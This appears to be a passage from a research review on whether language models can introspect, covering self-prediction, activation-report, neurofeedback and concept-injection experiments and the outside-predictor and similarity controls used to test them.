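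The comparison may have put the models that wrote the sentences at a disadvantage. They had to judge their temperature while running at it, and a high temperature can garble the reasoning as well as the sentence. The outside predictors ran at a temperature of 0. But models also ran at 0 when they judged their own sentences in a new conversation, and they still had no advantage over other models.

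That last result is mildly surprising, because a model rereading its own sentence has a clue that others lack. As it reads, it computes a probability for each next word. It could in principle work out how unlikely the sentence was by its own standards:

S = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | earlier words)

A high temperature makes a model pick unlikely words more often, which raises S. Another model can calculate S only with its own probabilities, which match those of the model that wrote the text less closely. Either the tested models did not use S, or other models' probabilities were nearly as good for calculating it.

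Temperature is also a poor test of whether a model can access its internals, because it takes effect only after the last layer. A model could fail to detect its temperature and still report on states that its layers compute.

Visible evidence can also be a record of past behaviour. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models wrote descriptions of themselves from observations of their behaviour, and outside observers described the same models from matching information. Other models reproduced the target's behaviour equally well from either kind of description, with an average score of 0.798. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that models predicted their own behaviour no better after reading their own past results than after reading another model's.

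### Predicting answers that nobody has seen

Binder and colleagues removed the visible text by asking about an answer the model had not yet given. In one example, the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount", and the question is what the second character of the model's continuation would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Because the model must give a property of the continuation rather than the continuation itself, it cannot succeed just by responding to the original prompt. The model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

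They fine-tuned one model, M1, to predict its own answers, and a second model, M2, to predict M1's answers from the same number and mix of examples. They then tested both on the same kinds of property as in training, using six sets of prompts that neither had seen. The table shows the accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, each in both roles.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other |
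|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Average | 49.0% | 34.2% |

The averages for predicting oneself and predicting a partner differ by almost 15 points. The difference was only about 1 point in the earlier tests of correctness, although those used AUC. As in those tests, comparing averages cancels out differences in general ability. Extra examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

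The trained models also seemed able to predict how variable their answers would be, even though their training examples contained only their single most likely answer to each prompt. When Llama predicted the second letter of the next animal in a list, its spread of predictions differed from its spread of real answers by an average of 8.7, compared with 21.3 after training to predict the other model.

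Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would change too. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent. If the model had relied on memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

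### Does self-prediction need a self?

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Some layers might compute that the next word is "Fuji", and later layers might extract its second letter. This would explain the models' trouble with long outputs such as stories, since a model cannot compute a long text before producing its first word. Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulated answer contains information that cannot be recovered from the prompt.

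But this process does not require the model to represent itself. The model could ignore the words "your response", work out how the sentence about the mountain continues, and report the continuation's second letter. Llama would predict its own answer correctly because it had worked out the continuation itself. GPT-4o might follow the same steps, arrive at "Everest", and answer "v". Thousands of examples could teach GPT-4o some of Llama's habits, but not everything Llama learned from its own training text.

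The wording of the training questions may have made it harder for GPT-4o to learn to predict Llama's behaviour, because the questions addressed GPT-4o as "you" even though the correct answers were based on what Llama did. Binder and colleagues think that tens of thousands of examples were enough to overcome this confusion, and say that early experiments supported this.

If M1's advantage comes from doing the same calculation that produces its answers, a sufficiently similar M2 should do almost as well. Binder and colleagues' models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama) differed in training as well as ability. Testing each pair in both directions controls for one model being better in general, but not for every model being good at predicting models like itself.

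### Measuring how alike two models are

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made similarity between models part of the test. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some of the OLMo models differed only in their random seed, which determines the random values that training starts from. None of the models was trained in self-prediction.

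Their ground truth was the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. For a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the direct preference of a model is

D = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

They then put the question in words, for example by asking which was the better English sentence, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. The stated preference, M, is the difference between the log probabilities of these two answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences. If model A's judgements draw on its own probabilities, its stated preferences should correlate with its own direct preferences more strongly than with model B's:

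r(A, A) > r(A, B), where r(A, B) = corr(M of A, D of B)

A model is always most similar to itself, so it would be expected to predict itself better than other models do, even without introspection. Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for an advantage larger than similarity alone would explain. They measured similarity by grouping pairs of models (such as two seeds of one model or two members of one family) and by calculating the correlation between the models' direct preferences.

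For grammar, the researchers analysed 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed to some extent. A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random seed about as well as its own. Only unrelated models had significantly lower correlations, by an average of 0.03. After the researchers adjusted for the similarity of direct preferences, correlations with unrelated models and members of the same family were 0.05 higher than with the model itself.

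In a second experiment, models had to say which of two words better continued a text. The test used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random items have no right answer, so models could not agree on them simply by knowing it. Again, models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves, and the results held for the largest models alone.

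These results are strong evidence that a model does not judge grammar by reading its own probabilities. Even within one model, the two measures of grammar never correlated above 0.25, although both usually picked the correct sentence. The results are weaker evidence about self-report in general, because the model was asked about English, not about itself. It should choose the grammatical sentence even if a rare word makes it assign that sentence a lower probability.

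### Why a near-twin can hide self-knowledge

The similarity control has another weakness. Imagine that model A bases its stated preferences entirely on its own probabilities, apart from some random noise. If s is the correlation between A's and B's direct preferences, then

r(A, B) = r(A, A) × s

This is a straight line, and A itself lies on it, because s is 1 when B is A. A has no advantage beyond what similarity explains, even though its answers draw only on its own probabilities. The absence of such an advantage in the real data therefore cannot rule out access.

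The position of the unrelated models does count against access. They would also lie on the line in the imaginary case, but in the real data they did better than their similarity predicted. This suggests that the stated preferences came largely from knowledge of English that the models share.

It would be more direct to ask whether A's stated preferences follow A or B where the two differ, much as Ashuach and colleagues did with correctness. In the imaginary case, the correlation between A's stated preference and the difference in direct preferences (A's minus B's) would be

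r(A, A) × √((1 − s)/2)

With r(A, A) at 0.2, this is only 0.02 for a near-twin at s = 0.98 and 0.09 for a less similar model at s = 0.6. The random error on 294 sentence pairs is about 0.06. A near-twin is the strictest outside predictor, but comparing a model with one leaves very little room to detect self-knowledge.

### Why the results can both be true

Binder and colleagues' positive result is compatible with Song, Hu and Mahowald's negative one, because Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Song, Hu and Mahowald's largest model had 405 billion parameters. Size may matter once a model is fine-tuned, since GPT-3.5 gained only 0.8 points from predicting itself.

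The result also depends on the task. Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict if a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5 per cent of the time. For this task, a general sense of when chatbots back down seems to work as well as Llama simulating itself.

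Two papers report an advantage without fine-tuning. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that models estimated their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped an outside model predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families did, even when those models were stronger. This advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which is not a reasoning model, so a model's access to its own written reasoning is unlikely to be the full explanation. Both results weaken the idea that only fine-tuned models predict themselves well. But models from other families are dissimilar to the model being predicted, so a comparison with them cannot rule out similarity as the explanation.

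In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, and subtracted the score available from base rates alone. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623 to one arithmetic problem, but answered 622 in nine of ten trials after the researchers added a misleading statement. When asked whether the added statement would change its answer, it said no. Further training improved such predictions in three families of open models. The researchers tested whether these gains carried over between models and concluded that they were not direct evidence of privileged access.

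Access to activations does not necessarily help an outsider answer such questions either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations in which a model had done something unexpected. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading Gemma's activations than with the transcript alone. The transcript may have contained most of the useful evidence, or the tools may have missed the causes. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output identified the relevant feature as the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

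Binder and colleagues' test has not been run on closely related models. Researchers could take two versions of one large model trained from different random seeds, fine-tune each to predict itself and the other, and score them on prompts where their answers differ. If each version still predicted itself better, shared training could not explain the advantage.

### Models that explain their own activations

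Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, studied internal states instead of outputs. A feature here is a direction in a model's activations that responds to a certain kind of text, such as city names. They took features from Llama 3.1 8B, along with descriptions generated by an existing automated method, and fine-tuned several models to produce those descriptions. Each model received the feature itself, as a list of numbers in place of a word.

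The table shows scores out of 100. For new features, another language model compared each description with the reference. For full activations, which combine many features, the score is the correlation between the real activity and the activity predicted from the description.

| Source of the description | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
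| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prepared translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of the target model explained the target better than Qwen and the much larger Llama 70B did. They conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did just as well, so being the same model gave no measurable advantage over being a very similar one.

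The two rows for Llama 70B suggest why. Its lists of activations differ in length from the target's, so it needs an extra layer to convert the target's activations into its own format. Llama 70B scored 12.6 on full activations when this layer started with random values, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the layer to match the two models' activations. Much of the target's apparent advantage therefore came from being fitted to its own representations. Li and colleagues say that similarity of activations predicts performance. They also point out that the target stayed fixed while a fine-tuned copy gave the descriptions, so the target was not strictly describing itself.

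The advantage is still useful. With only 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final performance on the various measures, compared with 24 to 66 per cent for Qwen. Training a model, or a closely related model, is therefore a good way to get descriptions of that model's features.

Li and colleagues found larger differences when models predicted the effects of interventions. In one task, they replaced some of Qwen3 8B's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". Qwen predicted the result exactly in 64.0 per cent of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 54.1 per cent. In another task, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, and Qwen scored 83.4 per cent and Llama 58.1 per cent. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0 per cent on the first task and 8.9 per cent on the second.

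A model can do well on the hint task by working out what it would have answered without the hint, so the simulation that could explain Binder and colleagues' result could also explain this one. These comparisons also used Qwen and Llama, which are not closely related. Only the feature task, of the three, compared the target with a nearly identical model, and the target's lead over that model disappeared.

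### Looking for a shared cause

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, examines the model's internal workings, so it does not depend on the choice of an outside predictor. It separately assesses whether a report is accurate and whether it is "grounded", meaning that it arises from the process it describes. They made 32 pairs of adapters for Qwen3 32B. The two adapters in each pair learned the same fictitious character's preferences from the same data, and both chose well on the character's behalf, but only one could state those preferences accurately.

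The accurate adapters showed greater overlap between choosing and reporting, but this could have been a side effect of how the researchers estimated each part's importance. To check this, they ranked an adapter's parts by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

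How accurately a model reported its preferences also seemed to depend on where it stored what it had learned. Qwen3 14B could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that preferences must be available early enough for the later layers to turn them into words.

This overlap is better evidence of a link between behaviour and report than a high score alone, because resemblance to another model cannot produce overlap within a single model. But the overlap varied widely between adapters, so the method distinguishes groups of adapters more reliably than individual ones. An adapter with little overlap might still describe its preferences correctly through an unrelated mechanism. The researchers call such an adapter a "correct confabulator". As the temperature case showed,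 a shared cause of behaviour and report does not establish privileged access either.

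## Input features in labels taken from a model's activations

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau examined activations to find out where a report came from. Other researchers have asked models to report on the activations themselves. They compute a number from the activations, keep the formula secret, and ask the model to predict the result. The number may simply reflect some feature of the text that the model was reading. An outsider can read that text too, so a correct prediction may not be evidence of privileged access, even though the outsider cannot see the activations.

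### Guessing a "brain activation" score

In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. For example, they might see a fear score while looking at pictures of spiders. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,200 short first-person accounts of right and wrong acts from the ETHICS dataset. One sentence in the dataset reads "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and a matching one has "hated" instead of "loved".

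The researchers ran each sentence through the model and averaged the activations at one layer over the whole sentence, which gave a single list of numbers, h. They then chose a direction w and calculated how far h lay along it:

a = w · h

Sentences that scored above the median got the label 1 and the rest got 0. The researchers chose directions in two ways. First, they used half of the sentences to find the direction that best separated right acts from wrong ones. Second, they ignored morality and used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, from most to least.

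The researchers then gave the model a series of sentences with their labels. The prompt described each label as a score of "the activation of your brain" and did not explain how to calculate it. A new sentence without a label followed the last example, and the researchers recorded whether the model gave "1" or "0" the higher logit.

Accuracy improved with more examples. It was highest for the moral direction, and higher for components with a lot of variation than for those with little. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that models can monitor and report some of their activations. But they conceded that their method does not reveal any metacognitive ability beyond what models show when they learn an ordinary task from examples in a prompt.

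### What the sentence already contains

A reader who saw a few dozen of these examples might notice that the sentences labelled 1 describe mostly wrong acts, or mostly right ones. She could then label new sentences quite accurately without knowing that the labels came from a language model, and so could Llama.

A theorem called the data processing inequality helps to make this precise. In words, processing a message cannot add information about it. If a sentence x produces activations h, and h produces a label y, then

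I(x; y) ≤ I(x; h) ≤ H(x)

H(x) is the uncertainty about which sentence x is, and I(x; y) is how much knowing y reduces that uncertainty. Singh and colleagues conclude that activations can only add information about how a particular model processes the sentence, not hidden facts about the sentence itself. They therefore require a test of privileged access to use labels that are hard to predict from x and easy to predict from h.

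No label could meet this requirement literally, because for any given model the sentence alone determines the label. The mutual information I(x; y) is therefore at its maximum, which is one bit for a label that splits the sentences in half. The requirement makes sense only for an outsider who lacks the model's parameters, and experiments must measure how much such an outsider can learn about the label from the sentence.

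### Shuffled labels and unprocessed words

Singh and colleagues ran two such experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In the first, they randomly shuffled the moral labels among the sentences before fitting the direction. This still produces a direction in the activations, but it no longer corresponds to right and wrong. They computed new labels from this direction and gave the models the same task. Both models had scored considerably better than chance on the original labels, but on the new ones their accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, which is the score from always giving the more common label.

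Shuffling the moral labels does not change the principal components, which are computed without them. Llama had also beaten chance on many of these components, although most have no obvious meaning. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second control, in which they trained probes on input embeddings, which represent each piece of text before the first layer processes it. They averaged the embeddings over each sentence, which preserves information about which words it contains but not their order. The probes learned from 100 to 400 labelled sentences, about as many as the models had in their prompts. The probes usually predicted labels computed from later layers at least as accurately as the models did.

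Such a probe is a crude outside predictor because it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". If it can match Llama, much of the information in the labels is available from vocabulary alone.

### Two names and a belief

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to how strongly a model's activations represent each candidate answer as it reasons, which is less visible than whether an answer is right. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with a false suggestion attached, such as a claim attributed to the BBC that the capital of France is New York. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

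To measure this, they took activations from the reasoning and inserted them one at a time into an unrelated prompt that began "Sure, I'll tell you about". They checked whether the model mentioned Paris or New York. The "belief dominance" of each answer is roughly the share of activations that made the model name it. The researchers grouped these scores into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 questions with their labels, and asked it to label new ones.

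On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that the task is hard to solve from the text because the examples have no apparent superficial patterns.

Singh and colleagues trained a probe on only the input embeddings of the subject (France) and the false answer (New York). It did about as well without the rest of the question or any sign that the two names conflicted.

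| Labels to predict | Model | Probe on two names | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |

The last column is a harsh standard, because the model's 30 examples included ten of each label, so it couldn't tell from them that one label was more common. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, Gemma scored 45 and 41 per cent and the probe scored 53 and 50. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably and are harder to persuade otherwise.

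However, the probe learned from 450 questions and the model from only 30, so the comparison does not show that an outsider with the same evidence would have done as well. The claim about superficial patterns is still wrong, because a simple classifier found one.

A further problem with reading these scores as self-monitoring is that the labels describe activations from an earlier run, in which the model reasoned its way to an answer. The model predicts the label without answering the question, so it has not produced those activations in the current conversation. At best it is predicting what it would do, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments, rather than reading its current state.

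Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried to rule out pattern matching by changing the activations without changing the text. When they injected an activation that encoded the false answer, the share of "high" labels that Gemma gave that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent. A predictor with access only to the text would not have changed its answers. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating the label from the names has to represent those names, and the injection alters that representation. Adding "New York" to the activations could therefore raise the estimate much as making New York more prominent in the prompt would.

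### Is a random direction a fair test?

A model might fail with shuffled labels even if it had some access to its activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per layer for each piece of text, and Singh and colleagues fitted the direction to 900 sentences. With more activations than sentences, the fitting procedure can generally reproduce any set of labels, even random ones, by combining chance patterns in the sample. The resulting direction may have little to do with how the model normally represents anything. Similarly, a person may know that she is anxious but be unable to report an arbitrary weighted sum of her neurons' activity.

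Ji-An and colleagues' results give this defence some support, since the models reported components with little variation less accurately. The paper also cites neurofeedback research in which subjects learned to control a signal more easily when it followed existing patterns of brain activity. But the defence makes the claim much weaker. If models can report only directions that correspond to something meaningful or prominent, those are also the directions an outsider is most likely to be able to predict from the text.

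The model also has to work out the direction from a few hundred examples, which may be too few even for someone who could see every activation. Training a probe on the activations with the same examples would test this. Ji-An and colleagues made such a comparison for principal components, and a classifier with full access to the activations did much better than the models. Singh and colleagues do not report one for the shuffled labels. Llama's failure would be good evidence that it cannot read arbitrary directions in its activations if such a probe scored well, but weak evidence if the probe also scored close to the baseline.

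### Does an equal score mean an equal cue?

The embedding probes show that a model could have succeeded by using the words alone, but not that it did. Two predictors that are each right on about 70 per cent of two-way labels will agree on about 58 per cent of items if their errors are unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and on nearly all items if they use the same cue in the same way. Singh and colleagues compare average accuracy, which cannot distinguish these cases. Ashuach and colleagues faced the same difficulty when outside probes matched their self-probes on the full test sets.

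The ethics sentences would allow a more direct test. The labels from the moral direction correlate with the collection's moral labels but don't always match them. The table shows four made-up sentences. The median score is 0.1, and sentences with higher scores, which mostly describe wrong acts, get label 1.

| Sentence | Score | Label from activations | Label from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I kept the wallet I found | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
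| I watered my neighbour's plants | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| I cheerfully sold him a car with no brakes | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| I stole a glance at the clock | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Reading for meaning gives the right answer on the first two sentences and the wrong one on the last two. A model with access to the activations could get all four right. Researchers could therefore score models only on sentences where the two labels differ. They would also need to give the examples to a second model. If Llama misreads "stole a glance" as theft, its activations and its answer will match without any self-monitoring, because both reflect the same mistake. A second model might make that mistake too, and its answer would then also match Llama's activations.

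Without such a test, the original claim is neither proven nor refuted. The shuffled labels are evidence against a general ability to read activations, but the embedding probes don't show which information the models used.

### First-order and second-order processes

Singh and colleagues argue that a model would not demonstrate introspection even by correctly predicting a label that no outsider could predict. Every computation in a language model uses activations. When a model judges whether a film review is favourable, it uses activations that represent sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. Reporting some other feature of the activations may be the same kind of task. The feature seems private only because people cannot identify it by reading the text.

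They reserve the word for second-order processes, which are about another process in the same system. Recalling the answer to a quiz question is first-order, while judging how sure one is of that answer is second-order. Two people may answer the same number of questions correctly, yet one may be much better at knowing which of their answers are right. Disturbing certain regions at the front of the brain can also impair people's confidence judgements without affecting their answers. Singh and colleagues want comparable evidence of a separate mechanism in models. At a minimum, they expect a model to distinguish a change to its activations from a change to its prompt. They test this separately with injected concepts.

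The objection that this asks for more than the original studies claimed is only partly right. Ji-An and colleagues state that their terms imply no equivalence between models and humans, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call their evidence of monitoring preliminary. But Ji-An and colleagues also presented their method as a way to separate first-order from second-order processes, so it is fair to ask whether it does. Singh and colleagues criticize the idea that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations. They accept that weaker kinds of self-knowledge, such as inferring one's own state the way one infers other people's, are much easier to establish.

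Their conclusion that no behavioural test could be enough is harder to defend. The comparison between two people's confidence is a behavioural test, and psychologists infer a separate process from the pattern of answers. Whether a report has a first-order or second-order source also matters less to an evaluator than to a philosopher, because a report that no outsider could match would be useful either way.

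### When a description of activations repeats the input

Researchers also use language models to translate activations into words, hoping to learn what another model is computing. These tools face the same confound. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (This is not the Li team that trained models to describe their own features.) One was Patchscopes, the method behind the belief-dominance scores. The other was Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about activations.

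The test questions were about facts related to the text given to the target model, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. As a control, the researchers gave an untrained copy of the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

| Average over six kinds of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

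On average, access to the activations gave no advantage over reading the text. To test whether the tools might only be recovering the text, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations. They passed its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64 per cent. A tool could therefore do as well as LIT by reconstructing the target's input and answering from general knowledge.

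In these tests, the same model usually served as both target and interpreter. Both had therefore learned the same general facts, such as that the United States uses the dollar, and a correct answer could have come from either. Li and colleagues designed a task in which the two models had learned different facts. When the interpreter had learned something that the target had not, it often answered from its own knowledge, and so attributed to the target something the target had never learned. Such tools may still be able to reveal information private to the target, but the usual benchmarks could not have detected it. A good test needs a target whose knowledge differs from the interpreter's.

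### Changing a score without changing the words

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. After seeing labelled examples, the model had to imitate one of the labels, for instance by writing a new sentence. Its activations shifted in the intended direction, but a model that has seen kind acts labelled 1 can achieve this by writing about another kind act. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters supplied the sentence. Even then, the examples could indicate what the label meant and so affect how the model processed the sentence.

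Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed both clues in *In-Context Neurofeedback* by giving the model no examples and telling it to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which it had to maximise without knowing how they calculated it. The score came from a probe that used the model's activations to measure, for example, how positive the sentence was. In a second condition they reversed the score, and in a third they replaced it with random numbers. A model in control of its activations should raise the probe's output in the first condition and lower it in the second.

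The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models on sentiment, morality and truth. In the sentiment test, the probe's output at the middle layer rose over time in all three conditions, including the one with random scores, so the rise did not depend on the feedback. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant but small, and they varied between models and datasets.

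This is a demanding test, and a model could fail it for lack of information. People in neurofeedback experiments try out different thoughts and see how the score changes. A model that repeats the same sentence may produce nearly the same activations each time, which gives it little to learn from. The result also does not prove that the models in the earlier study succeeded by following the examples, because Aoki and colleagues changed the task and did not test that explanation in the original one.

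In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by having other models attempt the task too. A writer model composed sentences to raise or lower a score computed from a subject model's activations. The researchers tested every pairing of five models, including each model with itself, and used 42 measures of the activations. Many of these measures were hard to guess from the text but less artificial than a direction fitted to shuffled labels. Some were random combinations of principal components, and others used the part of the activations that a sentence encoder could not reconstruct from the words.

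By the twentieth turn, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on a scale of about 100, and Qwen3.5 27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models barely moved theirs. To see whether the two successful models had benefited from access, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the pairs of different models:

effect = average + skill of the writer + responsiveness of the subject

If access helps, a model writing for itself should have a larger effect than the formula predicts. No model's effect was significantly larger. Gemma and Qwen were good at finding sentences that changed the score, whichever model's activations the score came from.

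In a second experiment, ten models had to raise or lower the score while the sentence stayed fixed, so skill at writing could not help. Seven showed no control. For Qwen3.5 27B, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, scores under the two instructions differed by up to 2 points in the right direction, after correction for results with random scores. A general reaction to seeing good or bad scores is unlikely to explain this, because it would have to favour the instructed direction on average across 42 measures. These three models seem to influence their own activations slightly, in a way that does not depend on the words they produce. The seven that showed no control included Qwen3 32B, which Aoki and colleagues had also tested, so the two studies' results may differ mainly because Baldelli and colleagues included newer models.

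## A general shift toward yes in reports of injected concepts

In neurofeedback tests, an outsider can often predict the labels by reading the same sentence as the model. Concept injection removes that clue. The experimenter changes the model's activations directly, leaves the text alone and asks the model whether it notices anything. The prompt is the same in altered and normal runs, so a model that can tell them apart must be drawing on its activations. But changing the activations can also change the model's answers to questions that aren't about its activations.

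### How an experimenter injects a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced the test in 2025. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread and recorded the activations at one layer just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activations from making the same request for each of 100 other words, which left mostly what is specific to bread.

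In the test itself, the experimenter adds this vector, v, to the model's activations, h, at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The later layers process h′ as if the earlier layers had produced it. If α is too small, the model usually detects nothing. If it is too large, the model rambles about the concept or writes nonsense.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept, without mentioning the concept before making the claim. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean",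 and the model denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean was calm.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each of many settings, so the best one produced about ten successes. In 100 trials without injection, none of the publicly released Claude models he tested claimed to detect a thought.

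Lindsey also tested whether the vectors simply make the model say "yes". He injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether Australia is larger than Asia and whether the model is human. At the strength used in the main experiment, Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often than usual.

### The same push on different questions

The rival explanation is that an injected vector disturbs every yes-or-no answer. The vector does not fit the text, so it may interfere with whatever computation supports the model's answer. Where the model would have confidently said "no", the two answers would become closer to equally likely, and it would sometimes say "yes" without having detected anything.

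Comparing how often a model says "yes" can miss this drift. If D is the logit difference and we count only the two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ). Moving D from −8 to −4 raises this probability from 0.03 to 1.8 per cent, which few experiments would detect. An equal change in D, from −2 to +2, raises it from 12 to 88 per cent.

The disturbance might add a fixed amount to every logit difference, which would make "yes" more likely, or it might shrink every difference towards zero, which would bring "yes" and "no" closer to equally likely. The table shows how each would affect four imaginary questions, with the probability of "yes" in brackets.

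| Before injection | After adding 4 | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Confident "no": −8 (0.03%) | −4 (1.8%) | −4 (1.8%) |
| Hesitant "no": −2 (12%) | +2 (88%) | −1 (27%) |
| Undecided: 0 (50%) | +4 (98%) | 0 (50%) |
| Confident "yes": +8 (99.97%) | +12 (over 99.99%) | +4 (98%) |

On questions that the model confidently answers "no", neither form of the shift visibly changes the answers, so the two cannot be told apart. Most of Lindsey's control questions are probably of this kind. His control therefore rules out a shift strong enough to make Claude answer "yes" when asked whether Australia is larger than Asia, but not a weaker one that could change a less confident answer about injected thoughts.

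### Small models shift on every question

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) directly measured the logit difference in Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters. Godet took the activations for a greeting in capital letters, subtracted those for the same greeting in ordinary type, and injected the result while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The control question was whether the model believed that 1 + 1 = 3.

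As the strength increased, the logit differences for the two questions rose together and followed the same pattern from layer to layer. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way. At a strength of about 6, Mistral answered "yes" to the question about the injected thought and "no" to the question about the sum. An experimenter who recorded only those two answers would have reported a successful detection and a clean control.

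Godet used only one arithmetic question as a control and compared the curves by eye. A reader who repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models reported mixed results in a comment on Godet's post. The detection curve separated clearly from the control curve for some concepts, such as "sandwich", but much less for others, such as "water". Clear separation was more common in the larger, 27-billion-parameter model.

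In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used more control questions on Llama 3.1 8B, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of eight layers and five injection strengths, the shift on the detection question had a correlation of 0.999 with the shift on the factual questions. The average difference between the two shifts was −0.006 logits, indistinguishable from zero. The yes-or-no question therefore provides no evidence that this model detects injected concepts.

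An informal replication on 14 open models from five families had more mixed results. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question only 0.013 logits further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat, but the models differed widely. Detection answers moved 4.14 logits further than factual ones in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.27 further in a Llama model with 3 billion. They moved 2.79 logits less in an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters and 2.83 less in a Qwen model with 32 billion.

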